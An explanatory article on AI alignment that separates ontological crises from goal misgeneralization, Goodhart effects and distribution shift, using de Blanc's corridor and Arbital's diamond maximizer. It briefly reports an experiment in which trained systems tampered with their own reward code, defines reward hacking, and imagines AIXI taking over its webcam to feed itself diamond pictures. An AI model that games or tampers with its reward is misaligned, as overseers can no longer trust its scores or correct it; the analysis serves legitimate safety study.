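# How ontological crises differ from goal misgeneralization, Goodhart effects and distribution shift

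## The four problems and how to tell them apart

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the concepts it uses to model the world and finds that its goal is no longer well defined in the new ones. The term comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which gives the example of an agent that discovers its corridor is one cell longer than it had believed. An ontological crisis is one of at least four reasons an agent can stop serving its goal. In goal misgeneralization, the agent has learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In a Goodhart effect, it pursues a measurable stand-in for the goal so hard that the stand-in no longer matches the goal. In distribution shift, it meets situations unlike those of its training.

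The four problems can look alike from the outside, since in each case a system stops doing what people wanted, but they need different repairs. More varied training often helps a system that learned the wrong goal from narrow experience, but it probably wouldn't help one whose goal refers to something missing from its current model of the world.

### Agents, models and goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as anything that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees, so a chess program and a person both qualify. An agent's policy is the strategy it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed.

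Many agents also have a world model, an internal account of how the environment works, which they use to predict the results of their actions. The model's ontology, or vocabulary, is the set of concepts it uses for states, objects and features. A road map and a soil map of the same county have different ontologies, and neither is wrong. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" for the same thing, but separating them is useful because an agent can revise its predictions a great deal without changing its concepts.

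A utility function gives each state of the model a number, with higher numbers for states the agent should prefer. It can therefore rank only the states that the model's vocabulary can express.

Designers seldom write such a function by hand for a modern system. Instead, they train the system, adjusting its policy over many trials so that it scores better. In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, a number that people or a program (the reward function) return for the agent's behavior. Deployment is the use of the agent after training, in whatever situations arise. Utility and reward are easy to confuse, and much of what follows depends on the difference. A utility function is the goal that guides the agent's own choices, while a reward is an outside signal that shapes the agent, which may not end up pursuing what the reward measured.

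### Definitions

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a program that learns to detect cars from data collected only on sunny days. What counts as a car is the same in snow, but using the program there is a distribution shift, whether or not it still detects cars correctly.

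Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal other than the intended one, although its training rewarded the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in a video game called CoinRun and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people ended up caring about food and love. A taste for rich food helped people reproduce when such food was scarce. The taste persists where rich food is plentiful, and people are extremely good at satisfying it.

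A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent keeps its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of capability and not goal misgeneralization. When it was given a new partner that always took a wrong order, its failure was goal misgeneralization, because it crossed the obstacles as ably as before but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties.

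A proxy is a measurable quantity, or a simpler goal, that stands in for the intended one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimization, and distinguishes four variants. The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark in 1975 about the statistics that monetary authorities try to use for control. In a popular example, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The number of dead cobras may have been a fair measure of progress before the authorities offered the reward. How far a proxy diverges from the goal depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search or training process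 favors high values of the proxy.

An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong illustrates an ontological crisis with a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose she had arranged her life around serving God. Her town and her working week haven't changed, and she did not misunderstand what her church taught her. But her goal referred to something that her new picture of the world leaves out, so the question of how well an act serves God no longer has an answer. The example somewhat understates the problem for a machine, because a person has other values to fall back on while she rebuilds her preferences, whereas an agent with a single utility function may have none.

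### What P(x) and P(y|x) cover

Machine learning has a compact notation for distribution shift. Let x stand for an input, such as a photograph, and y for the correct answer, such as "car". P(x) says how often each input turns up. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, says how the correct answer depends on the input. Together they fix how often each pair of input and answer occurs:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)

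A shift can therefore change P(x), P(y|x) or both. When snow arrives, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same, which is usually called covariate shift. A change in P(y|x) is called concept drift, and it means that the correct answer for the same input changes. Barboza and colleagues mention a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose now has a different effect. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds label shift, in which some answers become more common while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same, as when an illness spreads but keeps its symptoms. Label shift normally changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so the two expressions still cover it.

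Authors use these terms differently. Many call any change in P(x, y) concept drift, while Barboza and colleagues use "distributional shift" for a change in P(y|x) alone. In this report, distribution shift means any change in P(x, y), and concept drift means a change in P(y|x).

P(y|x) can also change when the way the world works has not, if x leaves out something relevant. In another example from the same paper, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover, but the records do not mention severity. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes too, although the treatment works exactly as before. A change in circumstances can therefore look like a change in the right answer.

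In concept drift, the rule that leads from x to y changes, but the terms that describe x stay the same. Despite its name, it is therefore not an ontological crisis, in which the agent's own concepts change. The closest case is probably in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which describes concept shift as a case where new knowledge changes the definition of a label and moves the boundary between classes. Even then, the space of inputs stays the same.

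Neither P(x) nor P(y|x) can represent a change in what x can describe. P(x) is a distribution over a set of possible inputs, and saying that it has changed means comparing the probabilities of the same x before and after. An agent that replaces its ontology has changed the set itself. The old distribution gives the states of the new model no probability, not even zero, because they are outside the set it is defined on. A change in P(y|x) also requires an x that exists in both ontologies, so that the old and new answers can be compared.

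Research on transfer learning, which applies what a system learned in one setting to another, includes this point in its definitions. *A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning* (2023) defines a domain as a feature space together with a distribution P(x) over it, and treats a change of feature space as a separate, "heterogeneous" case. According to *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* (2026), standard methods for a shared feature space cannot be applied directly in that case.

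Trouble begins even while the space is still shared. A common measure of concept drift takes the difference between the old and the new correct answer, |f_old(x) − f_new(x)|, and averages it over the inputs of one period. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show what goes wrong if the new inputs fall where the old ones never did. The old data do not determine f_old in that region, any value will do, and so the average is arbitrary. Their repair uses a technique called optimal transport to pair old inputs mostly with new inputs close by, and then compares the answers within each pair. This works because all the inputs lie in one space with a distance between any two of them. Two ontologies come with no such distance. Somebody has to supply a correspondence between the old states and the new, and finding one is just the problem that an ontological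 crisis poses. (The extension to ontologies is this reference's inference; the theorem concerns a single shared space.)

Chen and Xia allow x to be either the raw input or a representation that an earlier stage of learning produced. If x is the raw sensor data, whose format never changes, an ontological crisis does not show up as a change in distribution. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay fixed while its model changes. An agent might replace its model after thinking harder about data it already had, while its sensor readings continued as before. P(x) and P(y|x) would then be unchanged, even though the goal was no longer defined.

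### Terms of different kinds

The four terms name different kinds of things, so several can apply at once, and some often occur together. Distribution shift is a condition, a change in the situations a system meets. A Goodhart effect is a mechanism by which optimizing for a proxy makes it less reliable. Goal misgeneralization is an outcome of learning, and an ontological crisis is a loss of definition in the system's goal.

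Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, distinguish the condition that allows goal misgeneralization from the misgeneralization itself. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. In a small fraction α of the training mazes, and a larger fraction β of the deployment mazes, a mouse that does as well as possible at reaching the corner can still do badly at reaching the cheese. Because real training never finds the perfect policy, they allow the trained policy to score up to ε below the best achievable. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training for the highest average reward can produce a mouse that heads for the corner in every maze.

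They also study a training method in which an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible policy. A mouse within ε of the optimum for that method stays within ε of the best possible score in deployment. So the same shift can occur with or without the failure. Both results assume a fixed set of possible mazes, and to that extent a fixed vocabulary.

Goodhart effects and distribution shift are harder to tell apart because optimizing a proxy can itself cause a shift. A reward model, for example, is a program that has learned from people's comparisons which responses they prefer. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on such a proxy but fails the intended goal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents reward hacking as a form of distribution shift, since optimization leads the system to responses that the comparisons did little to constrain.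 Manheim and Garrabrant likewise link one of their four variants of Goodhart effects to out-of-sample prediction, which means using a statistical relationship beyond the data that established it.

An agent can also change its own situation when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back more slowly when fewer remain. While the agent was unskilled, every improvement in chopping increased its reward. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole forest, then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The researchers count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent's early experience was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible, and the agent had drifted toward the latter.

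Bengio and colleagues point out that a goal can be badly specified and then also generalize badly, although either fault is enough to misalign an agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites an experiment in which systems were trained where they could exploit minor flaws, such as rewards for telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward function.

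### Four questions and a control test

The following sections apply the same four questions to each case because more than one answer may be yes.

| Question | What a yes points to | What to vary while the other three factors stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's concepts change? | An ontological crisis, if the goal lost its definition in the process | Give the agent its old ontology back |
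| Did the situations change? | Distribution shift | Return the agent to situations like those of its training |
| Was a proxy under optimization pressure? | A Goodhart effect, if proxy and goal came apart as a result | Weaken the search for high values of the proxy |
| Did the agent learn the wrong goal from a correct specification? | Goal misgeneralization, if its skills survived | Substitute an equally skilled agent that learned the intended goal |

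Researchers differ on what counts as a "correct" specification. The Google DeepMind paper attributes goal misgeneralization to an underspecified goal, meaning that several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. Bengio and colleagues treat underspecification mainly as a kind of misspecification. Here a specification counts as correct if the feedback in training was right, as Shah and colleagues require, even if that feedback was consistent with more than one goal.

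The right-hand column gives the control test, in which we hold three factors fixed, vary the fourth, and see whether the failure remains. The test follows the logic of any controlled experiment, but we devised this version for this report.

When the mouse runs to the corner although the cheese lies elsewhere, its concepts have not changed, and its reward came from the cheese itself, so it was not optimizing a faulty measure. The failure disappears if the cheese is put back in the corner, so it depends on the shift. It also disappears if the cheese stays elsewhere but the mouse has learned to look for cheese, so it depends on the wrongly learned goal as well. The test identifies the ingredients on which a failure depends, but it will not always single out one, and it would be a mistake to insist on a single cause here.

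Sometimes one factor cannot be changed without changing another. Heavy optimization against a reward model also changes the distribution of responses, so keeping that distribution fixed requires an artificial constraint, such as limiting the search to responses much like those that people compared. After a change of ontology, restoring an agent's old concepts may give it back a well-defined goal but lose the better predictions that made it switch, and it may then fail out of ignorance. There may also be no bad score to observe, because the utility function may not assign the new states any value. It therefore helps to check whether it does before asking whether the value is right.

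## A corridor with one cell more than the agent believed

The corridor from de Blanc's paper is probably the cleanest case of a change in vocabulary, because it involves almost nothing else. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has always had five cells.

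Intuitively, the agent should now stand at the right end of the five-cell corridor. De Blanc also reluctantly accepts standing one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

The agent cannot keep its old utility function unchanged, because that function assigns values to only four cells. If the agent matched the cells by number, it would give the value 1 to cell 4, which is not the end, and no value to cell 5. The cell numbers are only labels, so a translation should depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states, which is de Blanc's first requirement.

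### Two models of one corridor

De Blanc works with finite state models. Each has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent makes a move, the model enters a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The new state and the reading may both depend partly on chance.

Each move has a transition matrix, with a column for every current state and a row for every next state. Each column lists the probabilities of the next states from one current state, so it adds up to 1. In the four-cell model, the matrix for "right" has a 1 in row 2 of column 1, because a step right from cell 1 always leads to cell 2, and a 1 in row 4 of column 4, because the wall stops the agent there. An output matrix gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Cells 2 and 3 of the four-cell model both give the reading "neither", as do cells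 2, 3 and 4 of the five-cell model.

The paper does not specify how the agent discovers its mistake, but walking the corridor once would be enough. If the agent starts at the left end, the old model predicts with certainty that the sensor will read "right end" after the third step right. The sensor reads "neither" instead.

### Fitting a map between the models

A translation map is a function from the states of the new ontology to those of the old one. De Blanc calls it φ. For each new cell, φ gives a probability distribution over the old cells, so here it is a matrix with four rows and five columns. The value of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ:

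U(φ(s)) = Σᵢ U(i) φ(i, s)

An exact map would match every move and every sensor reading. None exists here, because walking from the left end to the right end takes four steps in one model and three in the other. (Some concepts do meet conditions that guarantee a translation, as the section on temperature explains.) De Blanc therefore looks for the closest map. He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old cells to the new ones, which need not be a true inverse despite its name. He then asks that each model be able to simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. To simulate a step right in the new model, the agent translates its current cell into old cells with φ, applies the old matrix for "right", and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should match the new model's own prediction. The new model should simulate the old one in the same way, and the two should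 also agree on sensor readings.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a simulation falls short. It compares a true distribution p with an approximation q:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

The divergence is zero if the two agree and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. De Blanc treats each model's own predictions as true and the simulated ones as approximations. He then adds up the divergences for all columns of all the matrices. Neither corridor model involves chance, so each column contributes −log q, where q is the probability the simulation gives to what actually happens.

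He searched for the best pair of maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

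The ends correspond to the ends, and the cells beside them to the old cells beside the ends. The middle cell divides almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. (Its column adds up to 0.999 because of rounding.)

The map in the other direction is less sharp. For instance, old cell 3 goes to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. A step right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3. In the simulation, φ maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, the old model moves to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ gives new cell 3 a probability of only 0.283. That column adds about 1.26 to the total, using natural logarithms.

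De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle cell, which comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and as one of its two neighbors with probability 0.715.

### Three goals after translation

The paper translates only the original goal, but the same φ works for any other. (The calculations for the other goals, and the explanation of why they differ, are this reference's own.)

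| Goal in the four-cell model | Old utilities | Translated utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |

φ maps the new right end to the old right end. In both models, this cell gives a sensor reading that no other cell gives, and a wall there stops a step to the right. If φ gave the new right end even a small chance of being some other old cell, the simulated reading would sometimes be "neither" and the divergence would rise. This goal is about the easiest one could choose for the test, and it could have been defined as a goal about a sensor reading from the start, an option that comes up again with the remedies.

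The cells between the ends all give the same reading, so the agent can tell them apart only by their distances from the ends. In the old corridor, the second cell from the left was also the third from the right. In the new one, the second from the left is cell 2 and the third from the right is cell 3. A programmer who wrote "stand in the second cell" might have meant either description, and probably never had to choose between them.

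The agent's past use of the words doesn't settle the matter. Suppose it stood in the middle cell while it still believed the corridor had four cells. It would have thought it was in cell 3 if it had come two steps from the left end, but in cell 2 if it had come two steps from the right end.

The best-fitting φ splits the new corridor's middle cell about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. Suppose φ instead sent the middle cell entirely to old cell 2 while the ends still matched exactly. In the old model, a step left from cell 2 reaches the left end, but a step left from the middle of the new corridor reaches new cell 2. The simulation would then assign zero probability to what actually happens, and the divergence would be infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 3 fails in the same way for a step right. A split avoids both failures, and it is about even because the corridor is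 symmetric.

The meaning of the resulting 0.503 is unclear. It began as a degree of correspondence between cells, but the agent treats it as an amount of value. With the second-cell goal, the agent will still go to cell 2 if it can get there easily. But if the attempt had only a 50% chance of success and failure would leave it in a cell worth nothing, it would stay in the middle. This would make sense if 0.503 were the probability that the programmer would accept the middle cell, but the number was calculated from the fit between two sets of matrices, without asking the programmer.

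The third-cell goal has an odder result. The agent prefers new cell 4, although counting from the left still gives a third cell, the one in the middle.

Averaging works better for graded goals. Utilities that rise toward the right as 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which gives the middle cell a sensible value between those of its neighbors.

### The control test

The answer is yes to only one of the four questions, whether the agent's concepts changed. The corridor had five cells from the start, so the agent's situation stayed the same. Nobody trained the agent, so it could not have learned a wrong goal. There was no proxy either, because the programmer wrote the utility function directly in terms of cells. An agent that tried less hard to reach the right end would still have had no utility defined for cell 5. If we give the agent its four-cell model back, the goal is well defined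 again, though the agent will be wrong about where its third step leads.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes what is new in the world from what is new to the agent. It calls a state a "faux novelty" if the state is not new in the world but produces an observation that is new to the agent. If we count the sequence of readings along a walk as the observation, the fifth cell is a faux novelty.

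### If the corridor grows overnight

Now suppose the four-cell model was correct yesterday and builders added a cell overnight. The agent ends up with the same five-cell model as before, but the answer to the question about changed situations is now also yes. Removing the added cell would make both the old model and the old goal usable again, which isn't possible in the original case because no cell was added.

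*NovGrid* (2022) presents grid worlds for testing agents on changes of this sort. The world changes while the agent is working in it, so a door that needed one key may later need two. The paper calls a change that lengthens the best solution a barrier novelty, and a longer corridor would qualify. However, it assumes that the agent's mission stays the same, so it does not address what the mission means once the world has changed, which is the question here.

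The fitting criterion depends only on the two models, so it gives the same φ whether the corridor grew or the agent was wrong about its length. Work on belief change suggests that treating these cases alike may be a mistake. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, call a change of belief "revision" if it responds to new information about a static world and "update" if the world has changed. They argue that no single set of rules is adequate for both.

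*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example that shows why. An agent believes that the lights in two rooms, A and B, are either both on or both off. It then learns that the light in B is on. If it learned this from a photograph and knows that nobody has entered either room, it should conclude that the light in A is on too. If it saw a robot enter B and set off the motion-activated switch, it should conclude nothing about A. The same new fact supports different beliefs depending on whether something changed.

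Something similar holds for goals, though this application is again the reference's own. If the builders add the new cell beyond the old right end, the old right end is now cell 4. "Stand at the right end" might refer to a role, wherever the corridor stops, or to a place, the spot where it used to stop. The role translates to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the place to 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. So the second answer, which de Blanc found barely plausible, becomes reasonable.

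The other cells have not moved, so "stand in the second cell" becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 if it refers to a place. When the agent discovers the fifth cell, the end is clear and the middle is ambiguous, but the reverse can be true when builders add the cell at the right. If they insert it halfway along, the four old places survive as cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, and only the inserted cell has no counterpart. The map φ cannot represent a cell without a counterpart, because every column must spread a total probability of 1 over the old cells.

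If the goal was about a place, it should therefore be translated differently after a real change than after a discovery, but if it was about a role, the translation should be the same. The utility function does not record whether the goal was about a place or a role. In the discovery case this omission does not harm the original goal, because the right end has been in the same place throughout.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, trace much of the difference between revision and update to language. "The block is on the table" can stop being true unless it includes a time, as in "at time 0 the block is on the table." Once they attach a time to every statement, update comes very close to meeting the requirements for revision. A programmer could likewise specify whether the goal is the corridor's right end at the time the agent acts or at the time the goal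 was written.

An agent may also be unable to tell which case it is in. Sakama and Inoue, in *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, describe a reasoner that believes a bird has a broken wing and then sees it fly. The wing may have healed, or the belief may have been wrong from the start. They conclude that new evidence alone cannot in general decide between the two. An agent that takes three steps right and finds no wall is in the same position. A memory of having once reached the wall in three steps would suggest that the builders had changed the corridor, but neither model includes such memories.

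One objection to building φ from structure alone is that the evidence that makes an agent replace its model often shows how the old states relate to the new ones. An agent that finds that its old cell 3 was really two cells with a curtain between them already has most of φ. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes a related point about agents that encounter a completely new possibility. He separates revising what the agent is aware of from extending its beliefs, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can say how the beliefs should follow. Finding φ before translating U follows the same order, but gives little guidance on where φ should come from when the agent knows more than the two models contain.

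### Limits of the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants only to open the subject. The method covers only a certain class of ontologies. Hill climbing found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, so the best of ten runs may not be the best possible map. We can check the result by eye in a corridor. The method is also computationally intractable for large ontologies. The two corridor maps contain 40 numbers in total, while maps between two models with a thousand states each would contain two million.

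Readers raised other doubts in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical problems remain open. Another asked why the paper uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. The choice affects the result. If φ⁻¹ sent each old cell to exactly one new cell, it would reach at most four of the five, and the divergence would be infinite for any move into the fifth. The criterion therefore pushes the search toward maps that spread an old cell over several new ones, and a measure without infinite penalties might have treated the middle cell differently.

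De Blanc also leaves new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models to others. Later work on transferring skills between tasks partly addresses these problems. *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency* (2024) uses maps in both directions between domains with different states and actions, though according to the paper, errors in the maps and the dynamics model have larger effects over longer horizons.

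*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) defines maps that preserve the structure of a decision problem, and proves that they can carry an optimal policy from one problem to another if the two share enough structure. The definition requires optimal actions in one problem to correspond to optimal actions in the other. We must therefore already know what counts as success in both problems, but an agent in an ontological crisis knows this only for the old one.

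## The diamond maximizer: a goal whose terms drop out of physics

The corridor had a right end in both of the agent's models, so the agent only had to find it again. A goal is harder to carry over if the new model doesn't contain the objects that the goal mentions. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to explain AI safety research, explores this with a diamond maximizer, an agent that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond.

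Nobody wants a diamond maximizer, but its goal looks very precise. The agent tries to maximize the number of carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to (share electrons with) four other carbon atoms. Because diamond seems easier to define than human values, any remaining difficulty must come from something other than writing down the values. To rule out other sources of difficulty, the agent also has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself.

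Even so, the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model of the world. The guarded diamond, a later case, involves the same difficulty.

### Why AIXI cannot pursue diamonds

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that needs far too much computation to run. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a webcam frame, and a reward, both as numbers. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs that take its past actions as input and predict its observations and rewards. AIXI drops the programs that predicted wrongly and weights the rest by simplicity, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest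 expected reward up to some future date. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a certain length that run within a certain time.

AIXI itself cannot have an ontological crisis, because its goal is to maximize reward, which is one of its inputs. De Blanc points out that a goal defined over an agent's inputs survives any change of model, since the inputs stay the same. The amount of diamond in the universe is not an input. To maximize it, AIXI would have to count the diamonds inside its best program, and there is no general rule for finding them in an arbitrary program. The program might model every atom in an unknown format. In one Arbital example, it simulates a different universe and motivates a superintelligent civilization there to predict AIXI's inputs. Only the program's outputs have a known meaning, because they have to match the data from AIXI's webcam.

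AIXI could pursue pictures of diamonds instead, because pictures are inputs. But then it might build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds, and it wouldn't need any real diamonds.

### A universe of classical atoms

The programmers therefore need hypotheses they can read. Suppose it is about 1900, and they understand chemistry but not nuclear physics. They restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes made entirely of classical atoms. Each atom is a basic token in the simulation, with a type (carbon is type 6) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. Diamond is then easy to count, because it is every type-6 atom bound to exactly four others of type 6. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

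The thought experiment makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the simulations include whatever ad hoc rules they need to match everything the programmers had observed, because classical physics was already wrong about some familiar phenomena (it implied that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths). Second, every simulated universe contains one special computer that runs the agent, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches the webcam into predicted webcam data. Without this second assumption, a description of the universe's atoms wouldn't specify where the agent is or what it sees.

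From here the agent works much like AIXI. It starts with a probability for each atomic universe, adjusts the probabilities as observations come in, and works out how much diamond to expect from each action:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h) D(h, a)

Here h is one of the atomic universes and P(h) is its current probability. D(h, a) is the amount of diamond there would be in h up to some future date if the agent takes action a now and keeps choosing the same way. The agent takes the action with the highest total. If the real universe were made of classical atoms, nothing obvious would stop this agent from filling it with diamond.

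### The discovery of the nucleus

In 1909, physicists in Manchester fired particles at thin gold foil, and a few of the particles bounced back. Ernest Rutherford concluded that an atom has a tiny, dense nucleus. AIXI-atomic could run the same experiment but could not directly draw the same conclusion. Nuclei are not basic objects in any of its hypotheses, so it would have to explain the result in terms of atoms.

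It could keep the ordinary atomic laws and add each odd result as an exception, but the list would grow with every experiment. Or it could suppose that its universe contains an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. This second hypothesis has to describe the computer only once. If the description takes 10,000 bits and each odd result adds one bit to the list of exceptions, the two explanations are equally simple after 10,000 odd results. After 10,100, the computer hypothesis has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the list. (These figures are this reference's own illustration.) Arbital also predicts that the giant computer would be the simplest atomic explanation of quantum experiments, and so would win.

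AIXI-atomic now treats the diamonds it sees through the webcam as simulated objects that contain no type-6 atoms. It still tries to maximize diamond, but in the outer universe that contains the giant computer. Arbital concedes that it isn't obvious how the agent would behave. It would probably have little reason to turn real graphite into diamond unless it expected this to affect the atoms outside the simulation.

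### Zero probability and constant utility

We can describe AIXI-atomic equally well as having a false belief or an odd preference, because both descriptions predict the same behavior.

To see this, imagine another agent that does believe in quantum universes and gives them a total probability of q. It assigns every quantum universe the same utility c, whatever happens there, and counts diamond only in atomic universes. Call it the indifferent agent. It values an action at

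EU′(a) = q c + (1 − q) EU(a)

where EU(a) is the value that AIXI-atomic gives the same action. The term q c is the same for every action, and 1 − q is positive as long as q is below 1, so both agents rank all actions in the same order. (This assumes that the agent's choices do not alter q.) Evidence for quantum physics pushes q toward 1 but leaves the relative weights of the atomic universes as they were, and the agents go on choosing alike.

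Suppose q is 0.999999. The indifferent agent can either fill a quantum universe with diamond, or destroy all the diamond in it to gain one extra atom of diamond if the universe turns out to be atomic. It destroys the diamond, because that option has an expected gain of a millionth of an atom and the other has none. This is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

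Programmers could also produce the indifferent agent by accident. In de Blanc's mathematics, an agent that replaces atoms with quantum fields has no utility for the new states. But if the agent's software simply ran the old counting routine on the new model, the routine would find no type-6 tokens and return zero for every possible future. In practice an undefined goal could therefore look like a constant one, with no error message to warn anybody. (This inference is the reference's own.)

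Arbital compares this to people who learn that everything is made of atoms and conclude that love and free will can't exist. Their desires respond to people as the brain ordinarily represents them, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires.

### Utility rebinding and carbon-14

Intuitively, an agent that learns nuclear physics should instead conclude that a carbon atom was "really" a six-proton nucleus with electrons all along, and go on making diamond. Redefining the terms of a utility function to refer to things in a new world model is called utility rebinding. According to Arbital, nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly overstated, because de Blanc's translation map is a candidate for small finite models, though his method would be hopeless for a model of the universe.

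The new physics may itself help translate the old goal. Colthurst (2013) gives the example of special relativity, which not only limited relative velocities to the speed of light but also specified how to combine velocities within that limit. Similarly, nuclear physics explains why an atom with six protons behaves chemically like carbon. Colthurst's larger objection to de Blanc is that a translated utility function can be well defined and still probably not be the one the agent really wants.

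Carbon-14 shows how this could happen. Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has two more neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds as other carbon but is heavier. It is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so a diamond made of it would gradually stop being diamond. The atomic model classed all carbon atoms as type 6. The programmers didn't know these atoms could differ, so they never decided whether weight or permanence mattered. The agent could now count as carbon every nucleus with six protons, only the stable ones, or only carbon-12, the most common kind, and the old utility function doesn't specify which.

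More physics wouldn't settle the matter either. Arbital draws a parallel with chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds, then learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Even if we knew every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain, including the size of its frontal cortex and its lack of recursive language, we would still have to decide how much to care about it. An agent that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would make this moral decision for us, perhaps without anyone noticing.

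Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from such rulings. An agent might first learn to rebind "carbon" to carbon-12, the clear case, then identify the doubtful cases and ask its programmers about them. Arbital recommends this over optimizing for a weighted mixture of the possible meanings, which is roughly what de Blanc's map did when it gave the middle cell a value of 0.503. But if the agent's goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, the agent may be unable to find them among the quantum fields to ask them.

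Asking the programmers may not be enough, because they may not know the answer. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples in which it seems fairly obvious how people would want the crisis to end. It describes one in which its author has no idea. The step from "carbon" to "six protons" is an easy example, and carbon-14 is a mildly hard one.

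### An ontological crisis or a misspecified goal?

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces a typology of ontological crises that the researcher Stuart Armstrong published in 2011. An agent that can no longer make sense of the world is harmless, but Armstrong considers this very unlikely. The danger is low if the crisis scrambles the utility function so badly that the agent can't influence its own score, and very high if the function is scrambled but the agent can still act on it. Armstrong rates the danger highest when the new function resembles the old one with a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change. With only a little noise, some of the safety precautions might still work.

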